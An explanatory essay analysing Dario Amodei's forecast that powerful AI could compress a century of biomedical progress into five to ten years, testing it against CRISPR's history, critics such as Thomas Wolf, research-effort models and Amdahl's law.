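# Dario Amodei's "compressed 21st century": how AI is supposed to speed up progress, and what limits it

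## What Amodei forecast, and what he has said since

The "compressed 21st century" is a forecast by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei (2024) predicted that biology and medicine would make 50 to 100 years of progress within five to ten years of the arrival of what he calls powerful AI. He expected this progress to prevent or treat nearly all infectious disease, eliminate most cancer, prevent Alzheimer's and double the human lifespan to about 150 years. He also expected gains in mental health, poor countries' growth, government and working life, though he was much less sure of those later in this list.

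Amodei came to AI from biology. He said on a podcast in February 2026 (transcribed by The Singju Post, 2026) that he took a first degree in physics and a doctorate in biophysics because he wanted to understand living systems well enough to cure disease. In the essay he mentions building probes to study small groups of neurons, and measuring proteins in bulk by mass spectrometry. He calls himself an informed amateur on economic development. He expected to get plenty of things wrong and hoped a group of specialists would write a better version.

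### Why he wrote it

Amodei gives four reasons why Anthropic talks mostly about the dangers of AI. Market forces will deliver many of the benefits whatever anyone says, but the risks depend on what people do, so talking about risks changes more. Companies that praise their own technology sound like propagandists, and he thinks it "bad for your soul" to spend too long promoting what you sell. He dislikes AI leaders who talk like prophets leading people to salvation. And the few people who discuss radical futures tend to fill them with uploaded minds and space travel, which puts everyone else off.

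He wrote the essay anyway because he thought people need something to fight for as well as something to fear. He also denied being a "doomer" and said he works on the risks because he sees them as the only obstacle to a very good future for humanity.

### What he means by powerful AI

Every date in the forecast hangs on this definition. Amodei avoids the usual term AGI (artificial general intelligence), which he finds imprecise and loaded with hype, and lists six properties instead:

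- The system is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, among them biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can prove theorems that nobody has proved and write extremely good novels.
- It has every channel that a person working remotely has: text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard and the internet. Through these it can order materials, direct experiments and give people instructions, with more skill than the most capable humans.
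- It takes on tasks that last hours, days or weeks and finishes them on its own, asking for clarification when a good employee would.
- It has no body, but it can operate laboratory equipment and robots through a computer, and could in theory design new ones for its own use.
- The computers that trained it can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, although slow software or the slow physical world may hold them back.
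- The copies can work on separate tasks or together, as human colleagues do, and developers might tune some of them for particular jobs.

Amodei describes the AI he has in mind as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". His argument needs a system that does nearly everything biologists do, including planning experiments and getting robots or people to carry them out, so a model that only answers biology questions, however well, is not enough.

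The five to ten years start only when such a system exists. In 2024 Amodei thought this could happen as early as 2026 but might take much longer, and he set the question aside. On what he called an aggressive timeline, the medical gains would arrive 7 to 12 years after he wrote, between 2031 and 2036. The forecast is conditional on powerful AI arriving, so a reader has to guess the arrival date to get a calendar year. A sceptic who expects powerful AI in 2050 can still accept the forecast, and cancer still being common in 2036 would not by itself refute it.

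### The two answers he rejects

Amodei disagrees with people who expect superior intelligence to build on itself and solve every scientific and engineering problem within seconds or days, an event often called the Singularity. He argues that hardware takes time to build and experiments take time to run, and that even a country of AI geniuses would hit those limits. Intelligence, he writes, "isn't magic fairy dust". He expects powerful AI to help build still more powerful AI, but thinks this will matter less than people imagine, because extra intelligence helps less and less once something else is scarce.

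The opposite answer is that social obstacles or a shortage of data already limit the pace of progress, so better-than-human intelligence would add very little. Amodei names the economist Tyler Cowen and the journalist Matt Yglesias as careful thinkers who have raised this concern, though he doubts that either fully holds the view. He replies that he can think of hundreds of scientific and even social problems on which a large group of very clever people would drastically speed up progress, especially if they could act in the world as well as analyse it. Much of the forecast depends on his own judgment of these examples, and nobody has measured the speed-up.

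His own position is a mixture that varies by field. For each task, he proposes asking how much being smarter helps and over what period, which he calls the marginal returns to intelligence. He expects slow experiments, missing data and laws to hold the geniuses back at first. Over the years, he thinks, they will find ways around many of these obstacles, for instance by inventing laboratory methods that replace animal studies.

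### Five areas, and how sure he is of each

The essay covers five areas, and Amodei's confidence drops as he moves away from the laboratory.

| Area | What he expects within 5 to 10 years of powerful AI | How sure he is |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and physical health | 50 to 100 years of progress | His "basic prediction"; he expects the details to be wrong |
| Neuroscience and mental health | Cure or prevention of most mental illness | Similar to biology, for the same reasons; "very uncertain" about conditions rooted in brain structure |
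| Economic development and poverty | About half of AI's health benefits reach even the poorest countries; 20% annual growth as a "dream scenario" | Optimistic about health, "hopeful, though not confident" about growth |
| Peace and governance | Democracies keep the upper hand and improve their courts and services | Sees "no strong reason" for AI to favour democracy or peace by its nature |
| Work and meaning | People find meaning outside paid work; the economy eventually needs a new design | Keeps it short for "a lack of clear answers" |

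The ranking follows from his framework. Amodei thinks intelligence obviously has high returns in inventing technology. Economies are harder because they are complex and full of people who can't simply be told what to do, and he mentions corruption and distrust of effective treatments. Politics has the further difficulty that clever AI can help both sides of a conflict, and he worries that it will be especially good at propaganda and surveillance, the tools of autocrats. He calls the triumph of liberal democracy "not guaranteed, perhaps not even likely". He describes the question of work as fuzzier and harder to predict, but does not say he is more pessimistic about it.

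Even in biology, Amodei supports some forecasts better than others. He gives reasons to expect a tenfold rise in the rate of major discoveries, but says he had no "rigorous methodology" for his list of specific cures.

### How the forecast changed in the retelling

Amodei has repeated the forecast many times, usually in fewer words and with fewer conditions. According to *Anthropic CEO阿莫代伊预言*, from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), he said on the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that AI working with the best scientists might make medical progress ten times faster and fit a century of it into five to ten years. He said this might even double the human lifespan.

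In January 2026, Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a companion essay about the dangers of AI. It repeated his definition of powerful AI word for word but gave a bolder forecast of when it would arrive. He wrote that it might be only one or two years away, though it could also be considerably further out, and he saw "a very strong chance" that it would arrive within the next few years. His main evidence for this timeline was that AI models had improved steadily as developers added computing power, and that AI already wrote much of the code at Anthropic, speeding up work on the next models. To illustrate the risks, he asked readers to imagine 50 million geniuses appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027.

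Amodei spoke more loosely on the February 2026 podcast, where New India Abroad quotes him as saying, "My instinct is we're about to cure a lot of diseases." He was more cautious in July. IBTimes UK's *AI Could Help Cure Cancer and Alzheimer's Faster* reports that he told the health news outlet STAT that AI was not yet producing ten years of scientific progress every year. He blamed the limits of current models, researchers' ability to use them, and the infrastructure around research. The last two matter for the forecast because better models alone would not fix them.

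On 15 August 2026, Amodei posted on X what was then both the boldest and the most self-critical version of his forecast. He was replying to the investor Gavin Baker, who had said that Amodei's warnings fed a public backlash against AI. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei defends AI warnings* (2026), Amodei blamed the backlash on a crisis of trust and said the most accurate criticism of AI companies was that "we haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world". He also said that promising a cancer cure was "more a cliché than it is inspiring, and most people think it is deceptive". Kalinic later quoted this line alongside Amodei's words to investors in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei Promises 'Age of Miracles'*.

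Yet in the same post, according to CBS News' *Anthropic is betting AI can help conquer disease and generate big bucks*, he wrote that curing most human disease would be possible in "~5-10 years", although that might sound crazy even to biologists. Business Today's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei predicts AI could eliminate most human illnesses* attributes his hope partly to his father's death from hepatitis C, a few years before drugs appeared that cure about 95% of patients. Amodei also expected Anthropic's own biology work to show early signs of progress within months.

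In September he returned to the claim after Anthropic announced a discovery by Claude, which Mion (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*, describes as a molecular machine that may offer a new way to edit genes. This time he added a condition, saying that the goal could become reality if AI were used at every stage of biomedical research and development, according to the Chinese outlet 界面新闻 in *Anthropic CEO：AI有望在未来10年内“治愈大多数疾病”* (2026). That would take much more than a good model, since those stages include animal studies, trials and manufacturing. In the same month he called for AI companies to slow down.

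For its stock market listing, Anthropic released a video for investors on 10 November 2026 in which Amodei said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade". According to Financial Express' *'Cancer, Alzheimer's will be relics of the past'*, he also said that humanity could reach an "age of miracles" "if we do this right". Drug makers replied that biology and clinical trials would not move that fast, and critics pointed out that he made these claims while selling shares.

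The dates barely moved between the essay and the video, but the conditions changed. Less than a decade from November 2026 means before the end of 2036, which is also when the essay's aggressive 2024 timeline ended. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026) points out that the essay made the timeline depend on the emergence of powerful AI and set a different goal for each disease.

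In 2024 Amodei hoped AI would cut cancer deaths and cases by 95% or more, though he expected some rare cancers to persist. He hoped it would prevent Alzheimer's but thought existing damage might be very hard to reverse. For heart disease he forecast only better treatment, and he thought most mental illness could "probably" be cured. The video covered all four with one phrase, in a sentence that counted the years from the present day. Anthropic's prospectus, as quoted by CBS News, is hedged more like the 2024 forecasts, referring to AI "potentially curing" such diseases. After the listing, Amodei again discussed the benefits alongside misuse, economic disruption and loss of human control, according to Open Magazine's *Can AI Deliver 100 Years of Medical Progress in 10?*

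### How close the systems of late 2026 come

If the years in the forecast are counted from now, powerful AI should be here or nearly here. There is strong evidence that current models have some of its six properties. According to Amodei, by January 2026 models were beginning to make progress on unsolved mathematical problems, and some of the best engineers he knew were handing over almost all their coding to AI.

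It is easier to test whether AI can work alone for days or weeks. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs for it, then finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, about two working days, and warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure anything longer. A system that fails half of its two-day tasks is still some way from Amodei's smart employee. Stronger models have come out since, but METR's test cannot show whether they can work alone for weeks.

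Anthropic also said, in a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. That is a steep rise if the measure is sound, but Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. By the company's figures, people still led about three quarters of the work in August. Most AI experiments run on computers, so research that depends on cells, animals and patients should be harder to hand over.

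Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab* reports that Anthropic has built a facility for physical experiments near San Francisco and wants Claude to direct robots there with little human help. Eric Kauderer-Abrams, who heads the company's life sciences work, said in September that using AI to automate the execution of lab work was in its "very early innings", and that the final test in biology would remain real lab work for a while.

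## The argument that discoveries could come ten times faster

In his 2024 essay, Amodei says he thinks powerful AI, which he likens to a country of geniuses, would make major discoveries in biology at least ten times as frequent as they are now. His prediction of a compressed century of medical progress depends on this estimate.

1. A few discoveries drive most progress. Biology makes about one major discovery a year, and together these account for more than half of all progress in the field. Most are tools for seeing or changing living things, such as microscopes, genome sequencing, the gene-editing technique CRISPR, and CAR-T therapy, which reprogrammes a patient's immune cells.
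2. Talent limits how often they come. The same few people make them repeatedly, many could have come years earlier, and the successful projects were often cheap afterthoughts.
3. Most of these discoveries do not depend on one another, so researchers can pursue many at once.
4. Many more talented researchers would therefore make them at least ten times as fast, and powerful AI would supply such researchers by the million.
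5. The rest of biology and medicine mostly follows from these discoveries, so the field would make 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten.

These are reasons to think that more intelligence would help, but they don't establish a tenfold speedup, which Amodei offers as a guess. He believes smarter scientists could make hundreds of such discoveries, so a decade at ten a year would yield only the first hundred.

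He made the same point about leverage in a November 2024 interview. According to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, he estimated that there had been around fifty such inventions in the whole history of biology, or perhaps a little over a hundred, and asked whether a million AIs could find a thousand. He contrasted the roughly $2 trillion a year that Americans spend on health insurance with the $1 billion or so that he thinks pays for discoveries of this kind, and said he would use AI to make more of these discoveries.

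### Why he doubts a century in one year

Amodei is very sceptical that any number of geniuses could do a century's work in a year, because too many things would have to go right the first time, including animal experiments and the design of microscopes and expensive laboratories. Each experiment takes a certain amount of time, and researchers need a certain number of rounds of experiments to learn what they cannot deduce. In the interview he said that for complex systems, running the experiment beats any modelling, however smart the modeller.

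If a project needs eight rounds of three-month animal experiments, each building on the last, it takes two years. A hundred laboratories could complete a hundred such projects in those two years, but adding laboratories would not make any one project finish sooner. This is why Amodei can doubt 100 years of progress in one year and still be open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years, an idea he admits may sound absurd.

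The illustration works only if the projects are independent. If each discovery depends on the one before it and takes two years, only five can be made in ten years, however many geniuses are working.

### Do a few discoveries drive most progress?

Nobody has counted. Amodei says "perhaps" one a year and "arguably" more than half of progress, and gives examples but no dated list.

Suppose major discoveries account for exactly half of progress and speed up tenfold, while everything else keeps today's pace. If the two halves simply add up, progress runs at five and a half times the present rate, which gives 55 years' worth in a decade, near the bottom of Amodei's range. Progress would be slower if a discovery were useless until the slower work was finished, a problem known as Amdahl's law. CRISPR, for example, has needed constant improvement to reach the right cells and avoid cutting the wrong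 genes, and Amodei says all of this work is necessary for safe use in people.

### What delayed CRISPR

CRISPR is also his main example of a discovery that came late. He writes that biologists had known about this part of the bacterial immune system since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes.

In bacteria, CRISPR is a stretch of DNA in which short repeats alternate with unique pieces called spacers. The spacers are fragments of DNA from viruses that attacked earlier. The cell copies them into RNA, which guides a cutting protein such as Cas9 to matching viral DNA. Biologists can direct Cas9 to a gene of their choice by changing the guide RNA.

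The dates below come mostly from the Broad Institute's *CRISPR Timeline*. The Broad is a party to the CRISPR patent dispute, but that matters more for who deserves credit for the last steps than for when they happened. The 1987 entry comes from the review article *CRISPR/Cas-Mediated Genome Engineering in Plants*, and the 2003 entry comes from the magazine Nautilus.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1987 | Yoshizumi Ishino's team in Japan finds odd repeats in the DNA of the bacterium *E. coli* |
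| 1993 | Francisco Mojica in Spain describes repeats in another microbe |
| 2000 | Mojica recognises that repeats reported from different microbes share the same features |
| 2003 | Mojica realises that the spacers are pieces of virus DNA |
| 2005 | Mojica publishes the match and proposes that CRISPR is an immune system; Alexander Bolotin in France describes Cas9 and predicts that it cuts DNA |
| 2007 | Philippe Horvath and colleagues at the food company Danisco demonstrate the immunity in yoghurt bacteria |
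| 2008 | Two groups show that RNA copies of the spacers guide the system and that it attacks DNA |
| 2010 | Sylvain Moineau's group in Canada shows that Cas9 cuts DNA at precise positions |
| 2011 | Emmanuelle Charpentier's group finds a second RNA that works with the guide; Virginijus Siksnys's group gets the system working in a different bacterium |
| 2012 | Siksnys's group, and Charpentier with Jennifer Doudna, report that they can reprogramme Cas9 |
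| January 2013 | Feng Zhang's and George Church's groups report gene editing in human cells |

These dates do not fit Amodei's account. Biologists first saw the CRISPR repeats in the 1980s, but did not propose in print that they were an immune system until 2005, or show it until 2007. It took about 18 of the 25 years to find out what the repeats were for, and fewer than eight to turn that answer into a tool.

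Missing data explains much of the 18-year delay. According to the review, CRISPR's function stayed a mystery because biologists lacked the genome sequences they needed to match the spacers. Nautilus reports that sequencing had become much easier by the early 2000s, when several other scientists began to wonder about the same patterns. A genius in 1990 could not have matched a spacer to a virus that nobody had sequenced. She might have thought of sequencing the viruses, but that had to wait for cheap sequencing, which is also on Amodei's list of major discoveries.

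Human limits caused some of the delay. Mojica had to search the older literature by hand to find the Japanese paper, according to *The CRISPR-Cas System and Clinical Applications of CRISPR-Based Gene Editing in Hematology*. He published the virus match two years after finding it. The idea also met disbelief. The Dutch microbiologist John van der Oost told Scientific American, in *5 Big Mysteries about CRISPR's Origins*, that his group first thought such a defence "way too sophisticated" for simple microbes. His doubts can't have delayed him much, since he published the discovery of the guide RNAs in 2008. Still, an AI that had read every paper and checked each new genome against every unexplained sequence would have shortened delays like these.

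Amodei's argument fits the years after 2005 better. In 2008, Luciano Marraffini and Erik Sontheimer showed that the system attacks DNA and wrote that it could be a powerful tool if someone could move it out of bacteria. The first report of this in human cells came four years later. Much of the work in between used bacteria, which Amodei says take days or weeks to grow, so a large team that set out in 2005 to build a gene editor might have saved several years. But some steps depended on earlier ones. The Broad Institute describes Charpentier's second RNA as the final piece of the natural mechanism, and editing in human cells followed only 22 months after she published it.

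### Successes, failures and ties

The history of CRISPR doesn't support the claim that a tiny number of people make these discoveries. The Broad Institute's timeline names about a dozen groups in eight countries. The same scientists may well be behind several other discoveries, as Amodei says, and he takes this as a sign of skill. But a scientist who has made one famous discovery also gets more money, better equipment and stronger students, which make a second one easier.

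CRISPR fits Amodei's description of cheap projects that nobody expected to matter. Eric Lander of the Broad Institute told its story in *The Heroes of CRISPR* (2016). As WBUR (2016) summarises his account, the early researchers wanted to understand salt-tolerant microbes, defend against biological weapons and make better yoghurt, not edit the human genome.

Such stories are prone to survivorship bias, the error of judging a method only by the cases that worked. Histories rarely cover the cheap side projects that led nowhere. If one in a hundred succeeds, each discovery takes about a hundred projects, each with its own experiments, and laboratory time would be scarcer than Amodei's examples suggest. The claim that discoveries could have come earlier also relies on hindsight, since in 1993 CRISPR was one of many unexplained patterns in DNA. A fairer test would start with a list of discoveries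 chosen without regard to how late they seemed, and measure the time between the arrival of the last necessary tool and each discovery.

Several groups also made the same discoveries at about the same time. Three linked CRISPR to immunity in 2005, according to the review *Advances in CRISPR/Cas9*, two reported reprogramming Cas9 in 2012, and two reported editing human cells in the same issue of *Science* in 2013. If a second team was months behind, the first team's talent sped up the discovery by only months, and extra talent would mostly have led to more simultaneous discoveries.

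A good reply is that the crowd arrived only at the end, when Mojica had already worked on the problem for a decade, as Lander recounts. More researchers would have helped most in the 1990s, when the field was nearly empty. AI could help in the same way if its copies spread out over neglected questions. It is unclear whether they would, because copies of one model share their training and may choose the same questions. Tuning some copies differently, as Amodei suggests, might help.

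### Are the discoveries independent?

Amodei says that "many, perhaps most" major discoveries do not depend on each other. But the history of biology he describes in the November 2024 interview sounds more like a chain. People invented microscopes to see cells, stronger microscopes to see inside them, X-ray crystallography to see DNA, sequencing to read it, and then CRISPR to edit it.

The discoveries he imagines AI making next are easier to pursue side by side. They include more selective gene editing, better cell therapies, control over stem cells, and ways to turn the immune system on or off. Scientists can start on all of these with today's tools, so the first few years could be very productive. Chains of discoveries would matter more later, when the best new ideas depend on tools that still have to be developed within the same decade.

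### What "100 years of progress" measures

Amodei states his forecast in terms of the progress that human biologists would have made without powerful AI. Nobody can observe that progress, so he suggests estimating it by looking at what the twentieth century achieved, extending the trend of the first two decades of the twenty-first, or asking what "10 CRISPRs and 50 CAR-Ts" would bring.

The number of inventions can rise tenfold with little effect on patients if the inventions are slow to become treatments. Results for patients, such as the fall in deaths from infection, also depend on sanitation, wealth and how widely people use a medicine. Amodei uses both measures, counting discoveries when he argues for the tenfold rate and using disease and lifespan to describe the result.

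The amount of progress AI could compress also depends on how much humans would achieve without it, and so on the number of scientists. That number grew quickly in the past. If it grew more slowly in future, humans would achieve less by 2100.

### Wolf's objection: answering is not asking

All of this assumes that AI could do what the people behind these discoveries did. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, disputes that in *The Einstein AI model* (2025). He agrees with Amodei that one or two paradigm shifts a year account for most scientific progress, but he doubts that current methods will produce an AI capable of them. He expects "a country of yes-men on servers" instead.

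He argues partly from his own life. He was a top student who could predict exam questions, but as a doctoral student he found he was a mediocre researcher, because he struggled to come up with ideas that weren't already in a book or to doubt what he had learned. He thinks people wrongly imagine Einstein as an exceptionally good student, when breakthroughs come from asking questions that the textbooks rule out, as Copernicus did about the Sun and the Earth. AI developers instead test their models on hard questions with known answers and train them to be helpful and compliant.

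Wolf does not accept the most famous example of machine creativity, move 37, which DeepMind's AlphaGo program played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. He considers it an excellent answer to a question set by the rules of Go, and says the equivalent of Einstein's achievement would be inventing the game. He repeated the comparison in an interview with Fortune (2025). He also proposed a test: train a model without some recent discovery and see whether it produces the questions that led to that discovery. He admitted this is hard when models learn from almost everything people have written.

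His objection is about whether powerful AI will arrive, so Amodei can accept much of it and keep his forecast. Amodei counts creativity as part of intelligence, and a system that only answered questions would not meet his definition of powerful AI. He also expects AIs to work like graduate students at first and to lead laboratories only later. A professor who once had 50 students would then direct a thousand. Early AIs could therefore speed up research even if people still chose the questions, although the number of people able to ask good questions would still be a limit.

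CRISPR is an awkward example for Wolf too. He repeats the claim that biologists had known it as an immune system since the 1980s, and presents its use for gene editing as a leap beyond existing knowledge. Yet Marraffini and Sontheimer had already suggested such a use in 2008, and the work that achieved it built on evidence that several groups shared. Many items on Amodei's list are tools, and inventing them may take less rebellion against accepted ideas than relativity did. CRISPR's origins support Wolf better, because the research began with curiosity about salt-loving microbes, which an obedient assistant told to cure disease would probably not have studied.

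The evidence has also changed since Wolf wrote that language models had produced no new knowledge by connecting unrelated facts. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, lists AI work that includes a proof about the equations of fluid flow, faster ways to multiply matrices, and a system in which AI agents propose and rank new uses for existing drugs. The mathematics does not refute Wolf, who predicted that AI would soon write proofs more elegant than the best mathematicians' and said this would not count as a breakthrough. The drug system comes closer to refuting him, because finding a new use for a known thing is one of his descriptions of a breakthrough, but people chose that task.

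### A second route to the same number

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse reach a similar figure by asking how much research effort a century of progress takes and whether AI could supply it. Amodei instead reasons from the history of a few discoveries.

The argument builds on *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a paper by the economist Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors. It found that since 1930 the effective number of researchers has grown about twentyfold, while technology has improved at a roughly constant rate. Each researcher therefore adds much less than before, probably because people find the easy ideas first.

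A simple formula shows what this means for a compressed century. Set today's research effort and today's level of technology both at 1, and let technology grow each year by

growth = 1% × effort ÷ (technology level)³

The cube represents ideas getting harder to find. It is close to the exponent of 3.1 that Bloom and his co-authors estimated for the whole economy. A century of 1% growth multiplies the technology level by about 2.7. The cube of 2.7 is about 20, so keeping growth at 1% would require about 20 times today's research effort by the end of the century.

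Fitting the same century of progress into ten years requires growth of 10% a year, which takes ten times today's effort at the start. By the end, ideas are 20 times harder to find, so the same growth takes 10 × 20, or about 200 times today's effort.

Researchers also get in each other's way, often by duplicating work. MacAskill and Moorhouse follow Bloom's team in assuming that 100 times the effort speeds up research only about 30 times, which means raising effort to the power of 0.75. On that assumption, some of the past slowdown comes from duplication rather than from ideas getting harder to find, so the exponent on technology falls to 2.4, though the effort required still rises steeply as technology advances.

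| Years into the decade | Technology level | Effort needed without duplication | Effort needed with duplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 22 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 45 | 110 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 200 | 530 |

MacAskill and Moorhouse use a slightly faster baseline, in which technology grows by 1.25% a year and the number of researchers by 4%. They conclude that effort must rise at least 600-fold over the decade, or roughly double every year.

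They think AI could do far more than that. They measure AI research effort by the number of human researchers needed to make an equal contribution. They estimate that the computation available for running models grows 2.5 times a year, and that better models make each unit of it about ten times as productive each year, so AI effort grows 25-fold a year. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. Even in their conservative scenario, where training runs stop getting larger, AI effort rises fivefold a year once it matches human effort, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. By their formula, that gives more than 300 years of progress.

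MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast, like Amodei's, is conditional. The decade in their estimate begins only when AI contributes as much to research as all human researchers combined, which they thought likely within two decades.

They also assume at first that thinking can replace every other part of research, then relax this assumption. Wages make up about 70% of research spending. If the rest, such as equipment and materials, stayed fixed, the effort needed at the start would rise from about 22 times today's to about 80. To allow for this, they require a 10,000-fold increase in effort over the decade, which their conservative scenario exceeds by a factor of a thousand.

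In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a harder case, which they credit to the economist Phil Trammell. Researchers first do the tasks they can split up, until almost all the remaining work is waiting for experiments that must run one after another. Each tenfold rise in effort then adds the same fixed amount to growth instead of multiplying it. Ten million times the effort raises growth to just under 20% a year, not far above the 15% that would count as a tenfold speed-up in this version. That figure doesn't allow for ideas getting harder to find, and MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that the case for a century in a decade "no longer seems clear" on this model. The result depends much more on how far research can run in parallel than on how many AI researchers there are.

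They also mean something different from Amodei by a century of progress. They average progress over all of technology, and write that a century's worth could happen with no progress in medicine at all, if mathematics, computer science and fields that rely on simulation moved fast enough. They expect a smaller speed-up where experiments are slow or expensive, and give drug development as one of two examples.

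## What limits the returns to more intelligence

How much AI can speed up research depends on what else research needs. Amodei adapted his phrase "marginal returns to intelligence" from economics, where the marginal return to labour or capital is how much more a firm produces when it adds some of that input and keeps the others the same.

Amodei gives the example of an air force, which needs both planes and pilots. Once it runs out of planes, hiring more pilots doesn't help much, because planes are the limiting factor. A second crew can fly a plane while the first one sleeps, but after that an extra pilot adds almost nothing until the air force buys another plane. Amodei expects powerful AI to make intelligence as plentiful as those pilots, so he asks which other factors will then limit progress.

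### Five limits and the ways around them

Amodei calls his list a guess. The last column gives the ways he suggests AI could loosen each limit.

| Limit | His examples | What more intelligence could do |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at a fixed speed; hardware and people are slow too | Learn from cells in a dish what now takes live animals |
| Need for data | Particle physicists have many theories and too little data to choose between them | Help build a bigger particle accelerator |
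| Intrinsic complexity | Nobody can predict a chaotic system far ahead | Invent tools that isolate or change one part of a complex system |
| Constraints from humans | Regulation or misplaced fear has held back nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators | Improve the clinical trial system, or help create jurisdictions where trials involve less bureaucracy |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light; erasing a bit of information takes a minimum of energy | Nothing |

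Amodei thinks biology is short of good data. The protein measurements he once collected were noisy and did not show which type of cell a protein came from or where in the cell it had been. Even a very intelligent analyst cannot recover information that was never recorded, so sceptical biologists conclude that AI will be of limited use. Amodei replies that they are picturing AI as a data analyst, whereas powerful AI could design the experiment that collects the missing data.

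Chaotic systems show most clearly how returns can diminish, because small errors in measuring the starting point grow exponentially. If errors grow tenfold every week, measuring the starting point a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by three weeks, and another thousandfold improvement adds only three more. This is an extreme case. Living things are usually more predictable because cells and bodies regulate themselves.

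Some human constraints are just inefficiencies, but others protect people. Amodei says that an aligned AI (one that shares human aims) would not want to break laws or harm anyone to get results sooner. Some of these constraints should therefore remain even as AI becomes more intelligent.

Amodei writes that over time intelligence "increasingly routes around the other factors", although they may never disappear and physical laws will stay fixed. He says the key question is how fast this happens and in what order. He suggests some ways around the limits but does not say how long each would take, and many of them are slow themselves. Physicists would still have to wait for a bigger accelerator to be built, and biologists would have to check a new cell model against real animals or patients before trusting it.

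### Could AI simply become clever enough?

These limits are also why Amodei, in a footnote, plays down the effect of AI that improves itself.

In the LessWrong discussion of Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, one commenter thought Amodei was picturing five to ten years with a million AIs a bit smarter than the smartest humans and perhaps 100 times faster, and saw no argument for why progress should stop there. The footnote partly answers this, since it claims only that extra intelligence will matter less, not that progress will stop.

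Greater intelligence is more likely to reduce the number of experiments than the length of each one. A mouse takes the same time to grow no matter who designs the study, but a much smarter designer might need three rounds of mice where a brilliant one needs eight. Amodei calls the number of rounds "irreducible", but it probably depends on how much researchers can deduce, and nobody knows how fast it falls as intelligence rises.

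### How much of a project can stay slow

The computer architect Gene Amdahl worked out in 1967 how much a computer gains from extra processors when only part of a program can use them. The same arithmetic applies to research. In a 100-week project, thinking, programming and analysis might take 90 weeks and waiting for experiments 10. If AI does that work 100 times faster, the 90 weeks shrink to 0.9 but the waiting still takes 10, so the project finishes in 10.9 weeks, about nine times as fast. If the work AI speeds up takes only 50 of the 100 weeks, the same speedup shortens the project to 50.5 weeks, about twice as fast.

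In general:

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ N)

Here p is the share of a project's time that AI speeds up, and N is how many times faster AI makes that share. As N grows without limit, the speed-up of the whole project approaches 1 ÷ (1 − p), which is ten for the first project and two for the second.

A tenfold speed-up is possible only if at most a tenth of the time the work originally took stays at the old speed. Amodei's range runs from fivefold (50 years of progress in ten) to twentyfold (100 years in five), so the share that stays at the old speed can be at most a fifth at the low end and a twentieth at the high end.

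Much laboratory biology involves long waits. Amodei says that growing cells can take days or weeks, animal experiments months, and experiments on people years. If a mouse study takes nine months and the researchers spend six of them waiting for the mice, instant thinking would make the study only one and a half times faster. To make it ten times faster, AI would also have to shorten the waiting.

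Amodei suggests that AI could learn more from a first round of experiments, so that the second can focus on the questions that matter. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that if experiments are scarce and AI research labour is abundant, it would be worth using the equivalent of millions of years of human research labour to design the most useful experiments and analyse the results. They also expect AI to reuse old data and to replace some physical experiments with simulations in fields such as biochemistry and pharmacokinetics, the study of how a body absorbs and clears a drug. But simulations depend on reliable measurements, so they work best where the data is already good.

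### More projects, same wait

Amdahl's law, as used here, limits reductions in latency, the time one project takes from start to result. Throughput, the number of projects finished each year, can still rise if a hundred laboratories run their two-year animal projects side by side.

Biology's throughput, or the number of discoveries it makes in a given period, can rise tenfold while every project takes as long as before. A patient who needs one particular drug cares about latency, which is how long that drug takes to develop.

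The number of projects that can run at once is also limited, because each one needs animals, equipment and somebody to handle them. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this capacity to grow as people move into running experiments, perhaps managed by AI scientists, and later as robots take over.

Running more projects can't shorten a chain of discoveries that depend on one another, even if AI makes each one far more useful.

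### Getting Amodei's number from Amdahl's law

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) uses Amdahl's law to explain why Amodei forecasts five to ten years rather than months. If roughly 90% of scientific labour is routine, such as running tests and screening compounds, and the other 10% is a chain of insights that each build on the last, unlimited AI for the routine part makes science about ten times faster.

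The match with Amodei is weaker evidence than it looks, because Liang did not measure the 90%. The same formula would give a fivefold speed-up if the routine share were 80%, and a twentyfold speed-up if it were 95%. Labour is also a poor guide to time, because a step that takes hardly any labour can take up most of a project. A researcher may spend an afternoon treating mice and then wait three months. Liang leaves physical delays out of the model and says that they would add further time.

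The model treats a task as a long series of decisions. A person has to settle the new ones, for which the AI's past knowledge is no guide, and must also check the AI's work, correct its errors and divide up the job. Human effort is then

effort = (share of new decisions + checking + correcting + dividing) × size of the task

Better AI shrinks the terms in brackets, but a task twice as big still takes twice the human effort. As Liang says, this follows from the assumptions. The simulations are more useful for judging the size of the gain. When 10% of decisions were new and the AI got 95% of the routine ones right, people still had to put in 38% of the effort the task would take without AI, mostly to correct mistakes, so the gain was less than threefold. The tenfold figure requires AI that does routine science with almost no errors or supervision.

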